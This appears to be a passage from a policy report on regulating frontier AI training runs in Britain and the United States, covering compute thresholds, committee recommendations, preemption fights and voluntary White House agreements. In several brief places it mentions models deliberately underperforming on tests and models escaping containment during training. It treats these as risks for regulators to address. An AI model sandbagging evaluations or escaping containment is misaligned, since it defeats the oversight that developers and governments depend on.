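A legislature could ban training runs above a fixed size, such as 10^27 operations. Developers would know in advance whether a run was legal, except where there were disputes over how to count operations. But the legislature would have to keep lowering the limit as algorithms improved. A ban based on a model's abilities wouldn't need this adjustment, but developers couldn't tell whether it applied until they had a model to test.

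The law could require developers to test models at fixed points in every training run above a compute threshold, and to stop if the results reached a published level. A developer still wouldn't know whether it could finish a run, but it would know which results would end it. The tests would have to detect a model that deliberately performs badly.

Whether an unclear ban is acceptable depends largely on how likely one thinks it is that people will lose control of AI. If a single mistake could be fatal and irreversible, it is worth stopping some safe models to stop the dangerous one. Someone who thinks that outcome is very unlikely will see the threat of prison under a vague law mostly as a deterrent to useful research.

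### The lawsuit in California

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's existing laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

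The warnings make it hard for the companies to claim they were unaware of the danger. They are weaker evidence that any particular training run is an unfair business practice, because a warning about future systems doesn't establish that today's development is unlawful. If the nonprofits won, the judge would have to specify what the companies must not do, a difficulty shared with the drafters of the bans. The judge could use the threshold of 10^26 operations or identify specific models from the companies' records. An order would also generally bind only the companies in the case and those working with them, so other developers could continue.

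## Choosing the legal route in the United Kingdom

In December 2026 Britain still relies on voluntary testing, although Labour won the 2024 election on a promise of binding rules for the most powerful models and has had a large majority in the House of Commons since then. A British government also has no state laws like California's to work around. The obstacle is mostly Britain's dependence on American companies, because ministers fear that the country would lose access to the newest models if it passed a law.

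### From sector rules to a promised law

Under the Conservative government's white paper of March 2023, existing regulators would apply five principles, including safety, transparency and fairness, to AI in their own sectors, as Professional Security's *MPs on AI* explains. The white paper proposed no AI statute or AI regulator. This approach makes sense for a bank's credit-scoring program, which the financial regulator can examine along with the rest of the bank. It does little to regulate training runs, because a general-purpose model belongs to no sector until somebody uses it.

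In February 2024 the government partly conceded this point in its response to the white paper's consultation, arguing that developers of highly capable general-purpose models would probably need binding duties once governments understood the risks better. It suggested deciding which models to cover by combining the compute used to train a model with tests of its capabilities in risky areas, but it didn't set a threshold for either. A drafter working from this text would still have to decide whether a model must meet both thresholds to be covered, and what to do before a training run ends, when only the compute figure is available.

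The government also set conditions for legislating, which Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* quotes. Ministers would act if:

- existing safeguards were no longer adequate, and they had found a targeted way to reduce the risks
- they were not confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks

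Anyone can compare the conditions with the evidence, so it is a little unfair of Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, to call this the policy version of "mañana". By late 2026 the second and third conditions look easy to meet. The first is harder, because ministers don't agree on what a targeted law would do. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that in October 2026 ministers were still struggling to decide how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

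Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. That July, the new government repeated the promise in the King's Speech, which sets out planned legislation, but announced no AI bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that a bill would follow within a year. It would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give AISI more independence from ministers.

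This plan was modest and could have passed quickly, but the government delayed it in early 2025, partly to align with the new Trump Administration. Later that year, it talked of a broader bill that would also cover copyright. Copyright is much more contested, with musicians, publishers and film-makers opposing technology companies, so combining the two subjects made the safety rules harder to pass.

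The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* had discussed avoiding some of this by using two bills. The first would give ministers interim powers, and the second would create a regulator for frontier AI once safety standards had matured. The institute also wanted a clear timeline for any later bill so that developers could plan, but the government never published one.

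The Guardian reported in September 2026 that a plan for compulsory tests before release had lapsed that year. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported in July that Burnham's new administration had disbanded the technology department responsible for AI, and that peers had demanded an explanation of its strategy. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, now works from the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across government. This puts AI closer to the prime minister, but reorganising departments rarely speeds up a complicated bill.

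### How secure the voluntary access is

AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, but they still rely for access to models on the voluntary arrangement that began with the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. In 2024 a Commons committee wanted the government to name any developer that refused access and publish its reasons for refusing, Professional Security reported. Naming a company would put some pressure on it but would not give AISI access to the model.

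The government has had to negotiate to keep this access. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to Parliament in October 2026, described several weeks of talks with the companies and the American government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The talks succeeded, and AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But the talks suggest that Britain could lose early access even if it passes no law, and that the decision may lie partly with the American government.

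The results have been useful to the government as it tries to defend its own computers. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI found two OpenAI tools could break its hardest hacking test in five hours. Learning this before the tools go on sale would give ministries some time to prepare.

Voluntary testing offers much less when AISI and a company disagree. If AISI thinks a model is too dangerous to release and its developer thinks the safeguards are good enough, the developer decides whether to release it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor disclosure of incidents.

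Narayan has defended building expertise as well as passing laws. In a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the minister recalled that early laws protecting children in factories had achieved little until Britain created an inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The comparison supports hiring more experts, but it gives less support to the voluntary system, because the factory inspectors had a legal right to enter the mills and AISI has no such right to enter a laboratory.

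### The amendment to the cyber bill

The government has turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament, instead of introducing a separate AI bill. The bill updates the rules on how essential services, such as energy, health and drinking water, protect their computer systems. Using it saves time because a new bill would have to start from the beginning, but its structure suits operators of essential services much better than companies training AI models.

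The government first strengthened the bill's powers over suppliers. In August 2026 it proposed letting a senior minister order companies in critical sectors to stop buying from a particular technology supplier, or to disable or remove what they had already installed. The proposal adapts the powers Britain used against Huawei equipment in its 5G networks. According to *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026), the government could keep the supplier's name secret and would not have to send the supplier a copy of the order.

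A minister could presumably use this power against a dangerous AI model that a power company relied on. The order would bind the power company, which is in Britain, so it would not matter that the developer was in California. But the developer could keep training and improving the model, and it might not learn why it had lost a customer, which would make the problem harder to fix.

The amendment aimed at AI followed on 19 October. It is meant to help the government understand how AI-related security incidents occur and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Ministers would set the details through secondary legislation after consulting industry. A week earlier, Narayan had said in a written statement that ministers were considering how to identify and report near misses, and how to protect against a loss of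 control.

Smith, writing in UnHerd, an opinion magazine, reads the clause much more broadly. Smith says the government could inspect and test foreign AI companies, make them run their own tests, and penalise those that refuse. The two accounts are compatible, since ministers often take a broad power for a narrow purpose. Later regulations would determine how much of the power ministers used, so developers can't yet tell what they would have to do.

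The bill would cover a foreign developer through its British customers. Smith explains that a developer could count as a critical supplier if an energy company or a data centre uses its model. Suppose a Californian company is training the 500-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, and a British electricity company already uses the developer's previous model to schedule repairs. The developer might then be a critical supplier, and officials could ask for tests of the previous model and evidence that nobody can tamper with it.

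It is much less clear that officials could ask about the new run, because the new model has no British customers and a fault in it can't yet interrupt anyone's electricity. They might argue that a theft of its weights, or its escape from a test, would still threaten essential services. Whether that argument worked would depend on the final clause and on how broadly the regulations defined a risk to those services.

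A developer with no such customers would apparently fall outside the clause, even if its training run were ten times as large. The clause could cover a small model that controlled pumps at a water company, even if training it took a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations. On Smith's description, the clause applies to developers mainly because of how their models are used, so it would complement a compute threshold but couldn't replace one.

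Smith's account includes products built on open-weight models, but a developer that has published its weights may have no contract with the electricity company and may not know that the company uses its model. The government could ask the developer how it trained the model, but asking it to correct a fault in every copy would be pointless.

Smith also objected to the timing, because the government tabled the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, which left Parliament perhaps a single day to examine it. The reliance on secondary legislation makes this more serious, because Parliament can accept or reject such regulations but hardly ever changes their wording. That procedure would suit a compute threshold, which needs frequent updates, but it is a poor way to decide whether the government may halt a private company's research. A careful drafter would put that power in the Act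 itself, with its limits and a right of appeal.

### What Parliament's committees want

Pressure for a fuller law comes largely from Parliament. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that peers called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems in September 2026. The same month, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026) called for an AI bill and a new regulator.

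The human rights committee was mostly concerned with harms such as discrimination, invasion of privacy and sexualised deepfakes. It wanted to ban the most dangerous uses of AI, regulate others according to risk, and stop large developers from passing legal responsibility to the smaller companies that use their models. The last proposal is relevant to training, because a hospital that buys a biased or unsafe model can't change how the developer trained it. But a regulator designed to address these harms would need experts in employment, policing and data protection, while supervising training runs would require people who understand reinforcement learning and computer security.

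The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee dealt with frontier developers more directly. Its chair is Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, and its eleven members come from the three largest parties in England. The committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes how, on 13 October, it heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, and then questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. The committee published *Guardrails for growth* five weeks later. The table lists the ten gaps the committee found in British arrangements alongside the closest American measures.

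| Gap in Britain | Closest American measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risks | State definitions of catastrophic risk | Enacted |
| No legal power to get access to models | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Introduced |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Illinois audits, from 2028 | Enacted |
| Weak controls on internal use, training and containment | State summaries of internal-use risk | Enacted |
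| No proof of safety required before release | MONITOR Act | Introduced |
| No compulsory incident reports | State incident reports | Enacted |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | FRONTIER Act emergency orders | Introduced |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Introduced |
| Inadequate liability and redress | SB 1047's court-ordered damages | Vetoed |
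| Weak protection for whistleblowers | California and Illinois whistleblower rules | Enacted |

American states have laws on half of these subjects, although their rules are often narrow. A British bill could easily copy their rules on incident reports and whistleblowers and correct the known mistakes, such as California's failure to cover the Hugging Face attack. On the other half, Britain would have to go further than any American law in force.

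The fourth gap concerns training most directly. Containment means keeping a model inside the environment where its developer trains and tests it, for example by cutting off live internet access. The committee wants containment to be enforceable. OpenAI voluntarily tightened its containment after its September pause, so it could relax the rules if a competitor moved ahead. A legal duty would prevent that. An inspector could also check compliance without judging how capable the model was, so the duty avoids the main weakness of a licence granted before a run.

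The committee also proposed a regulator with the power to pause risky training. This is the strongest British proposal short of the private member's bill to ban superintelligence, and it would be the hardest to apply. The regulator would have to learn about a run before it finished, so it would need either a law requiring companies to report runs or detailed knowledge of what each company was doing. It would then need evidence that the run was risky, perhaps an escape from containment or a poor result in a test halfway through. Most of the runs would also take place abroad. The committee accepts that American and Chinese companies outside Britain's jurisdiction make the majority of the most advanced models.

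Google DeepMind is the obvious exception, since its headquarters are in London. A British regulator could question its managers and order its British staff to stop work, even if the chips were overseas. But if the power covered DeepMind and few of its competitors, Google could move the most sensitive work to California. A drafter could reduce this incentive by applying the same duties to every developer that sells in Britain, wherever its staff are, but this raises the argument over access.

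The committee thought no single measure would be enough. It recommended targeted legislation, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, new digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention. It also asked the government for a strategy explaining how these would fit together. Governments normally answer select committees within two months, so a reply is due around the middle of January 2027. Ministers have to answer the recommendations but don't have to accept any of them.

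### International agreement first

The government has not ruled out legislation. In a September letter about AI regulation, Narayan (2026) told Byrne that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration. But the government's main policy is to seek international agreement, arguing that no country can deal with these risks alone. Britain holds the 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of the largest economies that includes both the United States and China.

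Burnham set out the basis for these talks at a hearing on 30 November (transcribed in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He said that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene, and that developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, possibly working inside the companies, must be able to check whether developers are managing the risks. He also said developers should aim to keep powerful models in the hands of people who will use them well.

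The day before, AISI had written to Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. It believed, with great uncertainty, that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Better detection may explain some of that increase, but a government that accepts these warnings has good reason to want results soon.

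International rules have an advantage over British ones. If every major country required the same containment during training, no developer could escape the duty by moving, and none would lose customers to a less careful rival. The committee wants a global convention during Britain's presidency and has begun to collect evidence on how to get one.

However, seeking agreement first postpones the British bill without removing the need for one. The G20 works by consensus, so one large member can hold up an agreement, and its declarations are not legally binding. A treaty would bind the countries that ratified it, but in Britain a treaty does not by itself create duties for companies, so Parliament would still have to pass an Act. The G20 presidency also lasts only a year. If training compute keeps growing at its recent rate, a law introduced two years from now would apply to runs about 25 times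 as large as today's.

A government could draft the domestic bill while it negotiated, offer it to other countries as a template, and bring the duties into force once enough of them had agreed. Ministers might reply that publishing a bill would limit their room to negotiate. A minister has also told the human rights committee, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that fixed rules may not suit a technology that changes this quickly. This is a good reason to put numbers and test methods in regulations that ministers can update, but a weaker objection to basic duties, because an obligation to report a model's escape would make as much sense in 2030 as it does now.

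### Would a law cost Britain its access?

On 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, made the government's most direct case against a national law. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He told the BBC that the problem would come if Britain took a legal step and so "lost access to the frontier models". Constantin reported that Reynolds also opposed making independent tests before release a legal duty, less than a week after Burnham had made independent checks one of the four principles.

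Byrne replied that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Countries do this with cars, medicines and toys, most of which they import, and foreign manufacturers comply because they want the customers. By Byrne's argument, this would work even if Britain had no power over a laboratory in San Francisco, as long as the British market was worth more to the company than the cost of meeting the terms.

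Reynolds and Byrne are partly talking about two different kinds of access. British customers can use a model once its developer has released it in the country. AISI gets models earlier, and according to Constantin's account of reporting in The Guardian, officials fear that a new regulator could end this early access. A company might keep selling in Britain while giving AISI only the access the law required, as late as the law allowed. But a law could specify how early AISI must receive each model and what it may do with it, and the company couldn't then withdraw that access if its relationship with AISI worsened.

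The best available figures on customers' access come from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group. Smith reports its finding that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the European Union. Smith treats this as evidence that regulation slows access. But Britain had a rate of 7 per cent without any law on frontier models. The EU has a much broader AI law and its rate was only 4 percentage points higher, so an EU-style law might affect about four more releases in every hundred.

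The figures probably understate the harm Reynolds is worried about, because they count all releases equally. Losing the most capable model for six months would matter far more than a delay to several minor ones. Government departments already depend on such models. In two pilot programmes, they used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in their software, according to Narayan's written statement. A law meant to improve security would damage it if attackers could use a new model and British defenders couldn't.

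How likely a company is to leave depends on what the law demands. Suppose a developer earns $1 billion a year from British customers and keeps $400 million of it after costs. Extra tests, reports and an audit costing $20 million a year would not drive it away. But if a regulator paused its training for 90 days, leaving 100,000 chips idle would cost $432 million at the prices used earlier, which is more than a year's profit from Britain. The company might accept one such pause to keep its profits in later years, but if it expected a pause every year, it would do better to leave.

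So Byrne seems to be right about reporting, testing and whistleblower protection, and Reynolds has a stronger case against a British power to stop runs abroad. Companies may also resist even a cheap British duty for reasons outside this arithmetic, such as fear that 50 other countries will copy it with slight differences, or objections from the American government. Burnham told MPs that people in the leading companies, including Anthropic, had said that intervention was needed. But the companies could want global rules and still dislike rules that applied only in Britain.

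Terms of sale also leave a gap for training. If the terms apply to each product, a developer doesn't have to meet them for a model it keeps for internal use. Parliament could instead apply them to the company, so that any company selling a frontier model in Britain had to contain all its training runs and report escapes from them. This would cover internal use and the early weeks of a run. It would also require American companies to follow British rules for work done entirely in America, and that kind of law is the most likely to cause the quarrel Reynolds wants to avoid.

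Parliament could limit that risk by passing a law that holds testing powers in reserve. AISI would continue to work by agreement, and ministers could bring a legal duty into force if a developer refused access or hid a serious incident. Companies that cooperated would notice little difference, though some might still regard the reserve power as a threat. It would make their promises harder to abandon, and the government could use it without starting a new bill during an emergency.

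## Choosing the legal route in the United States

Rules on large training runs in the United States can take the form of a state law, an act of Congress or an agreement between AI companies and the White House. So far only the states have created binding duties that are still in force. Congress could compel much more but has passed no law on large training runs. The White House can reach an agreement in weeks, though the companies can abandon it in as little time.

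The routes also interfere with each other because Congress can override, or preempt, state law. Preemption has been one of the most disputed parts of every recent federal proposal.

### State law

California's governor signed SB 53 a year after vetoing SB 1047, and it took effect three months later. Illinois moved at a similar pace. Its governor signed a law in July 2026, and most of the duties start in January 2027. A California bill introduced in January 2027 would normally reach the governor by autumn and take effect on 1 January 2028. The baseline standards that California's experts recommended in November are therefore about a year away, unless two-thirds of legislators agree to treat them as urgent.

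A state can make any frontier developer that does business there publish plans, report incidents and pay for audits. In practice these rules apply across the country, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California and nobody trains a separate model for each state. But states can't control exports, and they have no classified intelligence about weapons or foreign hackers to use in tests. The Constitution also limits how heavily a state may burden trade with other states, which may give a developer grounds to sue.

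State laws are easier to undo than federal ones. The state legislature can amend them, a court can strike them down, and Congress can override them in all fifty states with one sentence in a federal statute.

### An act of Congress

Congress rarely passes AI laws. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which lists selected bills, showed one enacted law by August 2026, on sexual images published without consent. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors turned their June draft into a bill in seven weeks, a pace that a supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan called fast for Congress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, with no later action.

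Key terms in a law can also remain undefined for years after it passes. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report. Khan, who works at the Institute for Security and Technology, expects similar trouble defining "critical safety incidents" at AI companies.

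A statute can compel far more than the other routes can. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would forbid large developers from even developing a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. For most of the bill's transparency and reporting duties, each violation could bring a penalty of up to $1 million per day. Congress can also limit the president, as the bill's section on emergency orders would.

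A new president can't cancel a statute on the first day in office, the way Trump cancelled the 2023 executive order. But an administration unwilling to enforce the statute could still leave the Under Secretary's job vacant or write weak rules. The bill guards against this a little by letting state attorneys general who have signed up for the reports sue developers themselves. However, while a lawsuit by the federal attorney general is pending, no state can start a case against the same developer over the same violation, so even a weak federal case could shield a developer from state action.

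### Ceilings, floors and the fight over preemption

When Congress overrides state law, it can set a ceiling or a floor. The federal minimum wage is a floor, so California can require employers to pay more. Federal radiation safety rules for nuclear power plants are a ceiling, so a state can't add its own. For AI, the industry has mostly wanted a ceiling, and most safety groups want a floor or no preemption.

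In 2025, Congress came close to blocking state AI laws with almost no federal rules in their place, when a budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on them. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Such a budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, whereas ordinary bills usually need 60 of 100 votes, so the vote closed off the easiest route to preempting state laws. Preemption now requires a deal between the parties, as Jung (2026) argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*.

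President Trump tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. In November 2025 he declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", and on 11 December he signed Executive Order 14365. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that the order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also barred states with "onerous" laws from receiving some of the funding in a federal internet access programme.

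An executive order can't repeal a state law. Under the Constitution, acts of Congress override state laws but the president's instructions don't, so the Justice Department still has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. The privacy group EPIC contends that no federal agency can override state AI laws either, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That is a little too broad, because an agency's regulations can override state law if Congress has given the agency that power, but Congress has given no agency clear power over training runs.

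The threat doesn't seem to have stopped states from passing AI laws. In a legislative framework published on 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". A week later, New York's governor signed the amended RAISE Act. Illinois followed in July. Connecticut also enacted a broad AI law, although CCIA, the technology trade association, had requested a veto.

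### From a three-year freeze to a floor

The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. The preemption would have covered a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*.

Accounts differ on whether the draft would have overridden the state laws on frontier developers. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not. But Trahan's office wrote that it would "federalize" them, and Roll Call found no distinction in the text between federalising a law and preempting it. Roll Call's account looks more reliable, since SB 53 plainly regulates development.

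The time limit was sensible, but the draft would also have ended CAISI's powers after three years, so states would have regained their freedom just as the federal body lost its authority.

Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that on 16 June more than 200 state legislators, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove preemption. The near-even party split suggests that state politicians were defending their own powers as much as any party's view of AI.

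The sponsors narrowed the clause in July. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their protections for children and their rules for AI users, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. The narrower clause satisfied Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the draft and now backs the bill. Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, still listed the clause among its main concerns in *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*.

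On 19 November Trahan released a summary of another revision, which changes the clause to "floor preemption", under which state laws that protect people more than the federal law would survive. The full text isn't public yet, so the example below relies on the summary.

### A stricter California rule under each version

Suppose California responds to the Hugging Face attack with a rule that takes effect in January 2028. A developer would have to tell the state within 24 hours if one of its models escapes from a test and reaches somebody else's computers, even if nobody gets hurt. At 9 a.m. on Monday 5 June 2028, a large developer learns that a model has done this during reinforcement learning. The table assumes that any federal law has been in effect long enough to have a reporting system, and that Trahan's revision keeps the July bill's 72-hour deadline.

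| Federal law | Does California's rule apply? | Deadline to tell California | Deadline to tell the federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Tuesday 6 June | None |
| Great American AI Act draft (three-year freeze) | Probably not, because the escape happened during development | None | Tuesday 20 June |
| FRONTIER Act, July text (ceiling) | No | None | Thursday 8 June |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision (floor) | Yes | Tuesday 6 June | Thursday 8 June |

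Under the ceiling, California's attorney general could still sign up to receive the federal report, but would get it two days later than the state wanted. Under the floor, the developer files two reports, which is a small burden for a company of this size. The burden is larger if many states write different rules, because the developer must then check each one during an emergency.

The July text leaves some doubt about whether SB 53's existing 15-day rule would stay in force. "New" obligations could mean only those that a state adds after the federal law passes, which would leave SB 53 in place, or any obligations beyond the federal ones, in which case the federal law would override SB 53. The bill's official summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets, which favours the second reading, but a court would start with the text. Adding a date to the clause, such as "any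 obligation enacted after 1 July 2026", would remove the doubt.

The July ceiling also has a gap that California could use. The three areas it covers don't obviously include containment, shutdown orders or limits on using AI to design its own successors, all of which are close to what California's experts recommended. The state might therefore be able to order a company to shut down a model, even though it might not be able to require earlier reports. A developer would argue that such an order interferes with the federal system of emergency orders. The state could reply that the bill makes that system exclusive only for federal officials.

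A federal floor can be hard to draft because it isn't always obvious which rule is "more protective". For example, a state rule with a 24-hour deadline that covers only incidents in which somebody is injured would be stricter than the federal rule on timing but weaker on coverage. The simplest solution is to make developers obey both rules wherever they can, and to override the state rule only where they can't do both.

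### Whether a patchwork is a serious problem

The main argument for a ceiling is that fifty sets of rules would be expensive and confusing. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, but those figures cover AI of every kind. Only three states have laws on frontier developers, and those laws are near copies of one another, so companies doing large training runs face fairly little variation between state rules.

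A better argument against a federal floor is that the strictest large state would in effect set the rule for everyone, because a developer can't train a model to one standard for California and another for Texas. If California required a licence for each run, voters elsewhere would have no say in it. This matters little for incident reports but a lot for a power to stop training, so Congress could reasonably set a floor for reporting and keep the power to stop training for itself.

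A ceiling can also leave a period with no working rules. Under OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for "reverse federalism", Congress would copy the leading state laws and then preempt them. In a commentary on the proposal, Khan warns that switching off state law is quick, while developing test methods and training qualified auditors takes years.

The FRONTIER Act shows how this could happen. Suppose the July text became law on 1 March 2027, and its ceiling applied immediately to existing state laws. The bill requires developers to report incidents through a channel that the Under Secretary would have until 28 August to open. For almost six months, a developer might not have to report an escape to anyone except the police, and then only if lives were at risk. Congress could avoid this by delaying each part of the preemption until the matching federal duty was working.

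Changing section 9 to a floor would not restore all state law. A different section of the July bill protects verification organisations from lawsuits, including claims under state law. Unless the revision also changes that section, a state couldn't give injured people a wider right to sue a careless verifier.

### Agreements with the White House

The Trump Administration's own approach to frontier models is voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a process for federal agencies to review new models from companies that agree to take part. Khan calls this "voluntary preclearance". The reviews come before release, so they would affect a training run only if a company chose to share an unfinished model.

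On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, did not sign. The White House and leading companies set out a path to self-regulation in a related document, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the commitment as a positive step that leaves other questions unanswered.

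The administration then moved fast. On 4 October Trump announced a task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*. On 3 December it agreed dates with the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
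|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Make public a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet to check that it is keeping to the Accord | 31 January 2027 |

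The first deadlines fall 93 days after the signing, while Illinois developers won't need an auditor until 18 months after their governor signed SB 315. But the companies choose the auditors and write the standards, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The auditors will also start work up to a month before any minimum standards exist, and the last item is only an aim.

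None of the five items mentions training runs, and the companies haven't agreed to give notice of a run or to follow a compute threshold. The controls could still affect training. They are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report published by The Jerusalem Post. A model can gain such access during reinforcement learning as easily as after release. The Accord will amount to a weak containment rule if a company applies its controls to models in training, but nothing in the agreed dates prevents a company from applying them only to released models.

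The Accord is "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so the government can't fine a company for leaving it. The government can apply pressure in other ways. It buys AI services, and in June it showed that it could take a model offline with export controls. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that deceive consumers, and a public safety promise that a company never meant to keep might count as deception. This pressure depends on who is president, and either Trump or a successor could ignore the Accord without repealing anything.

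Voluntary agreements are a good way to try out a duty before writing it into law. If the auditors find by summer that nobody can test a company's controls properly, Congress will have learned this without having to pass a law first. But voluntary agreements are a poor substitute for law when safety conflicts with a company's interests, because a developer that falls behind its rivals can drop its promise to save time.

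### Before the new Congress meets

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it hasn't passed the FRONTIER Act by then, the bill will expire and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says Democrats are set to control both chambers, and expects the change to bring a federal standard closer but not to end the differences between states.

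The election makes a ceiling less likely. Axios predicted in June that if Democrats won the House, their own AI framework would probably replace Trahan's bipartisan bill. Democrats will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Trump has asked for a single national standard for over a year, and a floor wouldn't provide one. One possible bargain is a floor for reports and audits, with federal control over emergency orders, but neither side has offered it.

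The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). If the 120 days began with the October announcement, the report is due around 1 February, the day after the Accord's second set of deadlines. By then the New York law and most of the Illinois law will have been in force for a month, and California's legislators may be debating the baseline standards their new governor has promised.

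## Finding unreported runs and enforcing the rules

Most of the duties in these laws and bills depend on developers reporting themselves. The FRONTIER Act's disclosure statement doesn't cover training compute, and the bill puts no duties on cloud providers, so a developer could hide a run and leave little trace of it in government files. To enforce the rules, a regulator would have to learn of the run, work out its size, check whether the developer met its duties, and impose a penalty large enough to matter.

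*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) divides inspectors' work into confirming that the declared uses of large computing clusters follow the rules and confirming that there are no undeclared uses. The second task is much harder, because inspectors can't ask for the records of a run that nobody has declared.

### Learning that a run exists

A run of 10^26 operations is hard to hide completely. It might occupy 100,000 chips for 47 days and draw roughly 140 megawatts, including cooling and networking, which is as much as a small city. Chip sellers, landlords, power companies and hundreds of employees would each know something about it.

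| Source of evidence | What it can reveal | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own records | Operations, dates and purpose | The developer writes and keeps them |
| Cloud provider | Customer, number of chips and length of rental | Misses developers that own their chips |
| Chip sales and location checks | Who has enough chips, and where | Don't show what the chips are doing |
| Power use | Whether a site is busy, and perhaps whether it is training | Doesn't identify the model or its size |
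| Employees and contractors | Plans, and any attempt to mislead officials | Somebody has to risk their job |
| Evaluators inside the company | Records, staff and systems | Only see companies that admit them |

No single source of information is enough, but a developer would have to conceal a run from all of them to keep it hidden. A power company's report of a large new customer can prompt an official to ask who bought the chips.

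### The 2024 proposal for cloud providers

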